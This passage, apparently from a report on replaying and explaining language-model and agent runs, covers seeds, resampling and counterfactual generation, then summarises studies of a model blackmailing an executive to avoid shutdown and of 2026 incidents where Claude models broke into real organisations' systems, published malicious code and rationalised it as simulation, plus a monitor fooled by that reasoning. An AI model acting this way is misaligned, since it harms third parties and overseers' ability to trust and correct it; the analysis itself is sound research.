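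The printed differences may not have been harmless. The recorded code's next step was fixed, but a live agent that read a different login message might have acted differently. The table also supports the recommendation in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* to decide in advance which properties of a result matter, such as whether a program passes its tests, and compare only those. Liu and Lu's 42, 66 and 70 are all correct figures for how many runs could be reproduced, each based on a different list of properties.

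### When everything checked still matches

A rebuilt run can pass every check and still behave differently afterwards. One case had 65 steps and more than 1,300 requests to the apps, and both ways of using the seed reproduced its printed output, database and test results. Liu and Lu then added one command to each rebuilt copy, asking an app to send a password-reset code to a fixed address. Both copies gave the same reply but stored different codes, because their random number generators were in different states. When Liu and Lu gave the generators the same state before the command, the difference disappeared.

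Either code would have worked, so this difference did little harm. Another test on the same run showed a larger effect. The agent had logged in 20 times. It received 20 different login tokens when the seed was set once, but the same token each time when the seed was reset before every step. Liu and Lu had both copies log out and then use the run's first token to add a music playlist. In the copy with 20 tokens, logging out cancelled only the latest one, so the app added the playlist. In the other copy, logging out cancelled the only token, so the app refused.

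Anyone who tests an explanation by restoring a run and changing one step may therefore credit the change with an effect that came from something that wasn't restored. Liu and Lu do not estimate how often that happens. They built these continuations to expose hidden differences, and a smaller check of 12 runs from another benchmark found none.

### Saving the generator's state

Knowing the seed was not enough to reproduce the results in the AppWorld study, because they depended on when the software had used the seed. Restoring the random number generator's position made Pakhomov and Nijkamp's runs match, and saving the full state at each step would have removed the guesswork in the AppWorld study too.

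A random number generator's state takes very little storage. Bertrand and colleagues estimate about 2.4 kilobytes for the Mersenne Twister. Philox, a generator common in GPU software, needs only 24 bytes, for a fixed key and a counter that goes up as the program draws numbers. Reading and restoring the state can be harder. PyTorch does not let users set the whole Philox counter. When Bertrand and colleagues loaded a saved Mersenne Twister state into Python's built-in module, it produced the expected decimals but the wrong whole numbers, which is another reason to keep the original software.

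An agent may also have several random number generators, one in the software that samples the model's tokens and others inside its tools, and the investigator needs the state of each. Some serving engines make the token sampling easier to reproduce. Zhao and colleagues attach the random state to the request, so moving the request within the batch does not change its draws. SGLang calculates its random numbers from the seed with a hash function, a fixed formula that scrambles its input, so the seed can be enough to reproduce the draws in software like this.

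### Where exact replay is possible

| Setting | What an investigator can expect |
|---|---|
| The organisation's own machine, one request at a time | Exact replay with the same chip, software, settings and generator state |
| Its own shared server, with a deterministic mode on during the original run | Exact replay on the same deployment, if the mode covers the sampling settings in use |
| Its own shared server in standard mode | Often the same opening, then possibly different text; activations recomputed from recorded tokens will be close |
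| A different type of GPU | Different text is common in 16-bit arithmetic and rare in 32-bit |
| A model hosted by another company | Recorded replay; a seed, where the service offers one, makes a match more likely |
| An agent in a closed test environment | Exact replay, if the model meets the conditions above and the databases, clock and every generator can be restored |
| An agent using live outside services | Recorded replay of those services' responses |

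An investigator can combine exact and recorded replay in one run. If the bank runs the loan assistant on its own server in a deterministic mode, it can play back the credit agency's stored response and have the model recompute everything else. Even if the agency's systems have changed since the original run, the model receives the same tokens and can produce the same refusal.

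## Whether one run or the spread of possible runs should be explained

With a deterministic server and a full record, the bank can reproduce its refusal as often as it likes. But the same model, given the same application and a different random draw, would most likely have written "approve". An investigator therefore has to decide whether to explain the answer the applicant got or the range of answers she could have got.

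The choice matters more when the model reasons in writing before it answers. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that interpreting such a model from a single chain of thought is "fundamentally inadequate". Researchers can trace a single forward pass, but a chain of thought can take thousands of them, each followed by a random choice of the next token. The recorded text is one of many that could have followed the prompt, and a sentence that looks decisive in it may have had little effect on the outcome.

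### Restarting the model from a chosen sentence

The alternative is resampling, a method that comes from *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025). That earlier work counted a sentence as important if it changed how often the model got the right answer. *Thought Branches* applies the method to decisions, where there may be no right answer. To measure the effect of one sentence in a recorded chain of thought, an investigator proceeds as follows:

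1. Keep everything before the sentence exactly as recorded.
2. Let the model continue from there 100 times with fresh random draws, so that each continuation begins with a new sentence in place of the old one.
3. Set aside the continuations whose new sentence means much the same as the old one. Software does this by converting each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists.
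4. Classify how each remaining continuation ends, and compare the results with those the model gives when the original sentence stays in.

The comparison uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

importance = Σ p(outcome, sentence replaced) × log [p(outcome, sentence replaced) / p(outcome, sentence kept)]

The divergence is zero if the sentence makes no difference. If the loan assistant refuses 50 percent of the time with the sentence and 60 percent without it, the divergence is about 0.02. If the rates are 50 and 53 percent, it is about 0.002.

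Shah's Causal Agent Replay restarts an agent from one of its steps in the same way.

A model can also return to an idea after an investigator removes it. If the sentence "She missed a payment in March" were removed, the loan assistant might make the same point three sentences later. The outcome would then hardly change, and the missed payment would wrongly seem unimportant. Macar and colleagues therefore search each new continuation for the sentence closest in meaning to the one they removed. If it is close enough, they restart from that sentence, repeating the process until the idea no longer reappears. They call the number of rounds the sentence's resilience. Their stricter measure of importance uses only continuations in which the idea never reappears.

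### Whether a model blackmailed someone to save itself

Macar and colleagues tried this on a fictional scenario adapted from a test that Anthropic published in 2025. The model plays Alex, an AI that handles email for a consulting firm. Alex's emails show that the firm will wipe it in seven minutes, at 5 p.m., that only the new technology chief, Kyle Johnson, can do it, and that Johnson is having an affair. In some runs, the model writes sentences such as "My primary goal is survival" and then threatens to expose him. Anyone who read one of these runs would probably conclude that the model blackmailed Johnson to save itself.

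The researchers collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. They resampled each chain 100 times at every sentence, and another model sorted the endings into six kinds, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

Statements about survival were the easiest kind of sentence to remove, and usually did not reappear after one to four rounds. Their complete removal changed the outcomes by a divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a shift of two to four percentage points for a two-way outcome near 50 percent. Adding such statements also had almost no effect. Sentences that formed a plan, such as a proposal to email Johnson about the affair, mattered more, although the simpler measure had given all kinds of sentence roughly the same importance.

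This is good evidence that the sentences about survival did not cause the blackmail, but weaker evidence about the motive. Deleting "My primary goal is survival" leaves the emails about the wipe in the prompt, and the model could still be responding to them without mentioning it. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and accept that a model's internal state may differ from what it writes. To test whether the threat of shutdown mattered, an investigator could delete the emails about the wipe and resample from the beginning.

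The way an investigator changes the text can also affect the result. The researchers tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other runs had almost no effect. Sentences selected for the same meaning from those the model had produced at that point in its reasoning had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail entirely. Models often ignored or soon overrode text that did not fit what came before. A bank that tested its assistant with handwritten edits could therefore conclude that an influential consideration had no effect.

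### A bias spread over many sentences

The same study includes a case in which no single sentence was responsible. The researchers gave a smaller DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint favouring a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

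They then copied the first sentence of each chain of thought into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish it 100 times, and did the same with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they copied more of the text, and the rate usually rose gradually instead of jumping at one sentence. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. Across all the chains of thought, for example, the word "Wait" appeared 30 percent less often when the model had seen the hint.

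Someone who replayed one of these runs would have trouble finding the bias, because a chain of thought without the word "Wait" is normal and the shortage only becomes visible across many runs. But counting words across runs isn't enough to establish a cause. When the researchers had another model screen résumés, the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" came with a rejection 99 percent of the time but had almost no effect on the decision, because the earlier reasoning had already settled it.

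### Telling a repair from a lucky draw

Engineers face a similar problem when they try to fix an agent that has failed. They change something and run it again, and a success may be due to the change or to chance. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured how often chance alone is enough for a rerun to succeed. They gave 200 web-based tasks to three multi-agent systems, and 536 of the 600 runs failed.

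Rerunning the failed tasks from the start, with no changes and up to three attempts each, repaired 6.90 percent of them. Two popular repair methods did worse with the same number of attempts. Showing the system its failed answer and asking it to look for mistakes repaired 4.29 percent, and adding a second agent as a critic repaired 3.73 percent. The researchers also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. They had set the temperature to zero throughout, but the model's answers still varied, and so did the responses from live websites.

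One of the apparent repairs left the original fault in place. The agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, but the pages they retrieved did not contain the weather data. With both feedback methods, the agents reported that they could not work out the answer. In the plain rerun, they still had no data and said they had relied on general historical patterns, but the benchmark accepted their answer of 30 percent because it was correct.

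Luan and colleagues propose restoring the recorded run up to a suspicious step, telling the agent what seems to be wrong, and running the rest live. One such attempt repaired 20.15 percent of the failures, while restarting once from a randomly chosen step without advice repaired 3.73 percent. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the experiment does not separate the effect of choosing the right step from the effect of the advice. It also does not show how many of the repaired runs would have succeeded anyway, which would require resampling each case from the same step without the advice.

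Luck can also make an agent look safer than it is, as when a Claude model happened to stand down during the 2026 security incidents.

### The case for keeping the original draws

Suppose the loan applicant discovers that a clerk left out part of her income. Correcting the figure changes the assistant's probabilities from 0.55 to 0.70 for "approve", from 0.30 to 0.20 for "refer" and from 0.15 to 0.10 for "decline". Resampling would show that applications like the corrected one succeed 70 percent of the time, but she wants to know whether she would have got the loan on the day she applied.

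Courts also ask about individual cases. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give the example of medical malpractice, where a claimant has to show that the injury would not have happened without the doctor's mistake. Evidence that better care helps most patients does not establish what would have happened to a particular patient.

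Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, explain the difference using a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. At the lowest level, people observe which things occur together. At the next, they change something and watch what happens in new cases, which is called intervention. At the highest, they ask what would have happened in a particular past case if something had been different. Resampling is an intervention because it uses new random draws after the restart. To answer the applicant's question, the bank must keep whatever was random in her case, change the income and recompute. It can do this if it can recover the random draw, although nobody can do the same for a patient.

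Keeping the draws the same also removes noise from comparisons. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) imagine testing two models without knowing that they are identical copies. With separate random draws, the copies will give different answers to some questions, and it may take many runs to establish that neither is better. With shared draws, they give the same answer every time. The benefit extends to models that merely resemble each other, because of the formula for the variance of a difference:

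Var(X - Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) - 2 Cov(X, Y)

Shared draws do not change the first two terms. If sharing draws makes X and Y tend to succeed or fail together, the last term is positive and the difference is less noisy.

If the bank could not read the probabilities directly, it could use this to measure how much the clerk's mistake raised the chance of a refusal. With separate draws for the two versions of the application, the variance of the difference between their outcomes is 0.15 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.2175. With shared draws and the simple sampler that divides the interval from 0 to 1, only a draw between 0.85 and 0.90 makes one version end in "decline" and the other not. The variance falls to 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so the bank needs only about a fifth as many pairs of runs for the same precision. On standard tests of language models, Corvelo Benz and colleagues reached the same conclusions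 with up to 75 percent fewer samples.

Sharing random draws between two models does not change the average difference between their scores. But it can change how often one model's answer beats the other's when a judge compares them in pairs, because it changes which answers the judge sees together. With more than two models, even the ranking can change, no matter how many samples the evaluators collect.

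### Two samplers, two answers

The bank tries to answer the applicant by reusing the original draw, 0.91, on the corrected application. Its simple sampler assigns draws from 0 to 0.70 to "approve", from 0.70 to 0.90 to "refer", and the rest to "decline", so the result is still "decline".

If the bank had used the Gumbel-max method instead, each word would have had its own random number. Suppose the three numbers were 0.2, 0.1 and 1.6. Each total below is a word's random number plus the logarithm of its probability. At a temperature of 1, adding the random numbers to the scores would pick the same word.

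| | "approve" | "refer" | "decline" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random number | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.6 | |
| Total with the recorded income | -0.40 | -1.10 | -0.30 | "decline" |
| Total with the correct income | -0.16 | -1.51 | -0.70 | "approve" |

This time the applicant would have got the loan. Both samplers use the same model and probabilities, and both originally produced "decline". Running the model many times with fresh draws cannot show which answer is right, because both samplers approve 70 percent of corrected applications in the long run.

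These are single examples, and other draws could also have led to the refusal. If the bank knows only that the answer was "decline", it can take all the draws that produce "decline" on the original application and work out what share of them would produce each word on the corrected one.

| Method | "approve" | "refer" | "decline" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges in the order "approve", "refer", "decline" | 0% | 33% | 67% |
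| Ranges in the order "refer", "approve", "decline" | 33% | 0% | 67% |
| Gumbel-max | 33% | 0% | 67% |
| A fresh draw | 70% | 20% | 10% |

With the bank's original word list, using the correct income would never have turned this refusal into an approval, but it would have done so a third of the time if a programmer had listed the same words in a different order.

Oberst and Sontag showed the same problem with four possible outcomes and two orderings. In one case, a change turned a 2 into a 3 even though it left outcome 2 as likely as before and made outcome 3 less likely. To exclude such results, they proposed a condition called counterfactual stability, under which an outcome can switch from i to j only if j has become more likely relative to i. The Gumbel-max method always meets this condition. In the loan case, the correct income reduces the probabilities of "refer" and "decline" by one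 third each, so stability rules out a switch from "decline" to "refer", which the bank's original ranges allow.

Stability is an attractive rule, but Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that no data can test assumptions like it. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) makes a similar point about AI systems that predict the results of actions. Their accuracy, however high, does not by itself determine which alternative outcome belongs to a particular event.

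A language model differs from a patient here because its sampler is known software. According to Corvelo Benz and colleagues, PyTorch's default sampler and vLLM both use the Gumbel-max method. If the bank used one of these and saved the random numbers, the Gumbel-max answer is what its program would have done. The sampler's design is still unrelated to whether the applicant can repay a loan.

### The argument for a fresh draw

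Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, concludes that a fresh draw is generally the right answer. People use a sampler because they want a random choice, and on this view the particular algorithm is an implementation detail. The original run doesn't show what the model would have done with a different prompt. To find out what might have happened with the correct income, the bank should run the model on that income. This also works for models hosted by other companies, since it doesn't require access to the sampler.

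Beckers thinks the Gumbel-max method answers the narrower question of what the output might have been if it had also stayed close to the original. That is useful for some purposes, but the method makes it harder to find a small change to the input that would have led to a different result. In the loan case, the refusal stands 67 percent of the time under Gumbel-max and 10 percent of the time with a fresh draw, so an investigator who relied on Gumbel-max could easily underestimate how much the missing income mattered.

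This argument is persuasive for questions about how the model treats an application. It is less persuasive if the bank has the original random draw and someone asks what its program would have done with that draw. That question has a definite answer, and Beckers allows for a literal reading of a language model that includes its random number generator. But the answer describes the model and the sampler together, so anyone who reports it should say which sampler the bank used.

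### Rewriting a text with its original noise

A single comparison becomes harder to interpret with longer outputs. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 8B write a short story about Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island but ends up alone. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest with the random numbers from the original story. They could reuse those numbers because they had saved the random number generator's state at every token.

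The new story followed the old one word for word for a while, then departed from it and ended with Maeve reunited with her lost love. With fresh random numbers, the story departed after only a few tokens. In a larger test with 4,000 altered outputs, reusing the random numbers also kept the text closer to the original. Reusing them worked with the simple ranges as well, though not as well as with Gumbel-max.

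With the same random numbers, changing Lyra's name to Maeve changed the sad ending, but so did replacing the word "sea" with "blue". Deleting the word "trusty" changed only the last few words about the captain's fate, from being haunted by what-ifs to being lost at sea. These results are true of one run, but they don't show that the name Maeve generally leads to happier stories. To test that, a researcher would have to repeat the comparison with many sets of random numbers.

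Chatzi and colleagues did something like this to look for bias in Llama 3. They had it invent census records for 114 people, then changed each person's sex and regenerated the later details with the original random numbers. Income stayed the same or fell for most of the men who were changed to women, and stayed the same or rose for most of the women who were changed to men. The median incomes of the men and women in the original records were identical, so comparing the two groups would have missed the effect. Each comparison kept the randomness fixed, but the conclusion came from many comparisons.

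If nobody saved the random numbers, researchers can infer values that would have produced the recorded text. Many sets of values fit, so they sample from these and may get several alternative texts. Ravfogel and colleagues used this method to study edits to a model's internals and found that edits meant to affect only gender also changed unrelated text. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the method to student writing. It infers random numbers that fit a student's text, then reuses them with a prompt that asks for a different score. A setting controls how closely the new version follows the old. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) infers the randomness behind a general description of an agent's action instead of its exact tokens. An investigator could use this to ask whether an agent would still have issued a refund, regardless of how it worded the confirmation.

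### Which questions need many runs

| Question | What to run | Random draws |
|---|---|---|
| Which file did the assistant read, and what did the bank's software do with its answer? | The recorded run | None needed |
| How did the missing income affect the probability of the next word? | One forward pass for each version | None needed |
| Would this program have answered this applicant differently on that day? | One re-run with the income corrected | The original draws, with the original sampler |
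| How often does the assistant refuse this application after reasoning about it? | Many complete runs | Fresh |
| Did a particular sentence in its reasoning influence the decision? | Many continuations, with and without the sentence | Fresh |
| Did a repair work? | Many runs from the same point, with and without the repair | Fresh for each pair; sharing them within a pair reduces noise |

The claim in *Thought Branches* that one chain of thought is inadequate therefore holds for the last three questions, but not for the first three. When the model answers in one word, a single forward pass gives the probability of every word. Once the model reasons in writing, the chance of a refusal depends on all the chains of thought it might produce, so the bank has to estimate that chance by sampling. With 100 runs and a refusal rate near 50 percent, the margin of error is about ten percentage points,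 so the bank would need many more runs to detect small effects.

The bank may need to explain both the single run and the spread of possible runs to answer the same complaint. With its original sampler and the draw of 0.91, it could truthfully tell the applicant that she would have been declined even without the clerk's mistake. But that answer would leave out that the mistake had reduced her chance of approval from 70 to 55 percent.

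## What re-runs revealed about the 2026 Claude security incidents

When Anthropic investigated how several Claude models came to break into other organisations' computers during tests, it had the models' weights and a full record of what they did. Few people who want to explain a model's behaviour have both, so *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) is a good test of what re-runs can explain under favourable conditions. The investigators resampled from points in the recorded transcripts, usually after changing something, and didn't try to reproduce the runs token for token.

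### The incidents and the July explanation

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic found four incidents, covering seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each.

Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package in the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's, downloading users' data and deleting records. An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut that machine down. It then broke into another organisation's system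 and stopped after recognising a real company. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also lost its target, and entered a third party's machine after the command for abandoning the task failed. Anthropic found the Opus 4.6 incident last and made only a preliminary assessment of it.

Six weeks before the assessment, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had given a more reassuring explanation of the other three incidents. Anthropic said the models had read that they had no internet access and so, "arguably reasonably", mistook real systems for part of a simulation. It judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a model's disposition to act as its developers intend. It was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself.

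In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. It now attributed the attacks to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies what it is doing, and recklessness, a readiness to keep pursuing a task even when that could cause harm. Anthropic's earlier and later explanations rest on the same transcripts, so the difference came from further analysis.

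### Reading the models' reasoning

The investigators mainly read what each model wrote before each action, which requires a good record but no re-run. At action 81 of its run, Mythos 5 noted that a check on the repository's registration page "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action, it wrote that uploading to the real repository would be an attack and not acceptable, and then that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. When security companies' scanners later installed the package, Mythos 5 took the scanners for scripted actors in the exercise. In five places, it saw a sign that the environment was real and noted that its next step would work either way, although it was not considering a harmful action in any of those places.

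A transcript shows the reasons a model gave, but models do not always write down everything that affects their actions. An honest mistake and a convenient excuse can also look the same in a transcript. An automated monitor that Anthropic tested on the transcript had this problem. It flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When the investigators removed the reasoning and left the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

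The transcript may also be false, and a faithful replay would then repeat the falsified parts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents in an OpenAI test had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts examined. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its own four incidents.

### Showing the same evidence out of context

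The investigators tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet by showing fresh copies of the model each tool result from the run by itself and asking whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79 percent of the results pointed to a real system. During the run, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion about only three results, or about 1 percent. It had treated 72 percent as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the remaining 27 percent.

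So an inability to read the evidence did not cause Mythos 5's error. But the gap is weaker evidence of bias than its size suggests. The copies had to answer a question that the original model mostly did not consider. They also judged each result without the instruction that there was no internet access. That instruction was wrong, but it gave the original model a fair reason to doubt the signs.

The research model allows a better comparison, because it spent about 50,000 tokens reasoning about whether its surroundings were real. Fresh copies judged 66 percent of the evidence from that period to be real, while the original reasoning had judged 31 percent to be real, attributed 38 percent to a simulation and called 24 percent ambiguous. In 75 percent of the investigators' reruns of this part of the transcript, the model again concluded that it was in a simulation, so its original error was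 typical.

### Asking the model about its own run

The investigators also cut the transcripts off at many points, inserted a question from a human and sampled the model's answers. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in about 88 percent of answers that its actions might affect real systems. The figure fell to about 15 percent by action 250 and was near zero by the time the model published the package, around action 1,400. Meanwhile, the evidence that the internet was real had grown stronger. Software condensed the older part of the transcript twice during the run to save space, and after the second time the figure rose back to about 40 percent. The model's stated view seems to have depended heavily on the text it had built up about its situation.

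Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question described the reply as a private note that operators would not read (27 percent of answers, compared with 13 percent otherwise). In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5 percent. When asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2 percent without new evidence. Across all the cases in which it had admitted some chance of harm, when asked the same question, it withdrew the admission 56 percent of the time and stopped or cut back its actions 7 percent of the time.

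Anthropic warns that the wording of a question can change the answer, as it did with Opus 4.7. When investigators asked whether the model had authorisation to enter the company's system, it said yes in 75 percent of samples. When they then asked who had granted that authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had no such permission. The research model likewise admitted at least some bias in every answer, but the question had already described the bias. A question that spells out a fault invites agreement, so these admissions are weak evidence of what the models were doing at the time.

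### Making the evidence clearer

The investigators next edited the transcripts and resampled from the edited versions, as in the earlier experiments on chains of thought. They restarted Mythos 5 from two points, one where it was still exploring and one where it was about to commit to publishing the package. Before each restart, they changed or added a tool result to make the environment look either more real or more obviously fake.

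At the point of commitment, edits that added signs that the target was real changed what the model wrote. The share of continuations in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it went on to act outside the test stayed at about 45 percent. At the earlier point, the model acted outside the test in 74 to 89 percent of continuations, and the edits had no significant effect on how often it did so.

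Macar and colleagues found that models often ignore inserted text that fits badly with what came before. That cannot fully explain Mythos 5's behaviour, because it plainly took the new evidence into account in what it wrote but still carried on.

When the investigators added a line stating outright that the machine was live on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22 percent of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do so. This is the best evidence that the model's view of its surroundings had some influence on its actions. But the line was so unlike ordinary tool output that the model may have read it partly as a warning from the people running the test.

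A further experiment suggests that Mythos 5 kept going partly because it had already started. The investigators inserted a message reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. When the reminder came immediately before the model's next turn, it stopped at once in 90 percent of re-runs. The figure fell to 55 percent with one of the model's own turns in between, and to 40 percent with three. Without the reminder, it never stopped. The investigators saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research model transcripts.

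### Permission mattered more to Opus 4.7

Opus 4.7 had written during its run that the company's website and users were real, so more evidence of this should have made no difference. The investigators tested this, and then whether the model would respond to signs that it lacked permission.

| What the investigators added | Only read pages or data | Tried to change data, bypass access controls or scan the system |
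|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% |
| A record showing a long-established business | 50% | 16.7% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

These percentages are consistent with 48 re-runs per row. With that many, the fall from 69 percent to 23 percent after the site's notice is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the experiment could easily have missed a ten-percentage-point effect from the business record.

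Without such prompting, the model questioned ownership or permission in its reasoning in only 1.5 percent of re-runs. Its written reason for continuing was that the site was reachable from the exercise network and shared the target's name. This is the most satisfying explanation in the assessment because it identifies an assumption the model made and shows that removing it changes what the model does. It also points to a practical remedy, since none of the original instructions had stated which systems were in scope.

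### A decision to stop that may have been luck

One encouraging fact in July was that the research model had decided to leave a real company alone. Investigators restarted the model from the point where it had recognised the company and let it take up to ten more actions. It backed off in only 5.5 percent of these re-runs.

The investigators discovered the model's low rate of stopping only because they let the random draws vary between re-runs. In seeded re-runs that matched the original exactly, the model would have stopped every time, and observers might have become more confident that it reliably spares real targets.

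The model might still have stopped eventually. If it had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would have had about an even chance of stopping within 120 more actions, since 0.945¹² is about 0.5. But if whatever made it continue once would do so again, it might never have stopped. Anthropic says it does not know which of these possibilities is closer to the truth.

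Edits then showed that the model needed evidence of a real victim to stop, but that this evidence was seldom enough. When the investigators replaced the company's name with a fictitious one or made other details look fake, the model never backed off. It always backed off if they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never if they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated. With a neutral opening, it backed off 14 percent of the time.

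The investigators also changed the model's instructions to offer a command for ending the task, without penalty, if a fault in the environment had made it impossible. When they restarted the model at the point where its target had disappeared, it abandoned the task within four turns every time. When they restarted it after it had begun debating whether the internet was real, it abandoned the task within ten turns only 40 percent of the time. An early chance to give up would probably have prevented this incident, whatever the model believed about its surroundings.

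### Looking for unstated doubts

These experiments cannot show whether Mythos 5 internally represented the internet as real while writing that it was not, so the investigators analysed its activations with two tools. A natural language autoencoder turns activations into a paragraph describing what they seem to represent. The template lens, or T-lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word.

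In sentences that called the environment simulated, the T-lens picked up words of uncertainty such as "perhaps" at 11.6 percent of token positions, against 8.2 percent in comparable text. The autoencoder's descriptions indicated a real environment at 44 of the 234 actions where the model explicitly referred to a simulation. The second figure would be more informative alongside the rate for runs that really were simulated, where the same signal would be a false alarm.

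The investigators also looked for signs that the models were constructing excuses. They found stable signs in 103 (4 percent) of the 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had called its actions harmless. Anthropic offers an innocent explanation, which is that the model was in fact writing an argument for carrying on and the tool may simply have described that text. For the research model, the signs appeared in 10 of 210 answers where it said it would not attack a real target and then continued. The investigators found no reliable sign in answers where it chose to stop. But if they compared only the other 15 answers to the same question, fewer than one would be expected to show a sign at the same rate.

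Autoencoders can also produce made-up content, and Anthropic treats all these results as weak evidence. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it would mean for a model to hold a belief.

They put the most trust in the written reasoning and the follow-up answers, because they have the most experience interpreting those. That ranking seems backwards for questions about causes, since relying on the models' own statements misled Anthropic in July. They partly concede this in the assessment, where they express the most confidence in comparisons between conditions, such as those in the resampling experiments. Other language models graded most of the outputs, and a grader that is too strict or too lenient distorts a single rate more than it distorts the difference between two rates.

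### Starting again from the beginning

A model restarted partway through a transcript has its earlier actions in context, so some of its bad behaviour may just continue them. Claude models also had to simulate the surrounding systems, which they could not do perfectly. To avoid the influence of earlier actions, the investigators built simulated exercises that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope, and ran models on them from the start.

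Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, in 82 percent of 150 runs. Two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 percent and 33 percent of runs. In every harmful run, the model had written that its situation was fake in some way. This time it was right, so the experiment can't show whether the model was making an excuse or had recognized the test.

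The rates also depend on the setting. An automated auditor ran these simulations and tried to draw out bad behaviour, so Anthropic expects the rates to be higher than in a fixed environment. In separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tasks and the definitions of harm differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap is a reason not to treat 82 percent as the model's general tendency.

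Restarting later models inside the original transcripts gave mixed results. Opus 5 always declined to continue from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing the package, but almost never from the point where the research model had begun attacking its target's neighbours. These tests covered only one turn, and each model was continuing another model's work.

The newer models do better in simulations, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training improved them or whether they more often realise they are being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports figures that fit either view. In more than 1,800 scenarios, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its test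 environment 3.1 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. But it also said more often than earlier models that it suspected it was being tested. As models get better at recognising reconstructions, re-runs will reveal less about how they behave elsewhere.

### The search for a cause in training

To find out how Mythos 5 came to reason this way, the investigators examined its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Mild forms of biased reasoning, such as arguing that a forbidden shortcut was technically allowed, appeared in 3.4 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and 2.0 percent near the end. If the rewards had reinforced the habit, the rate should have risen. In about 0.025 percent of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by reasoning that its surroundings were simulated,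 which was true in training. Anthropic suggests that models trained largely in simulations may come to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

The strongest evidence came from changing the training. The investigators continued training a half-trained version of Mythos 5 with more exercises designed to teach boundaries, including impossible tasks that reward the model for accepting failure. They then scored the models' reasoning across 12 simulated scenarios on a scale of 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more bias. The average was about 5.2 for the half-trained version, 2.8 for the version with the extra exercises and 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic had left early forms of these exercises out of the released model's training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake.

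Biased reasoning was probably one contributing cause, but Anthropic found no definitive root cause. It may not be the main reason Mythos 5 stood out. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had worse average scores for bias than Mythos 5, yet took severely harmful actions in only 21 and 22 percent of the simulated exercises. Something else, perhaps greater persistence or skill, must account for much of the difference.

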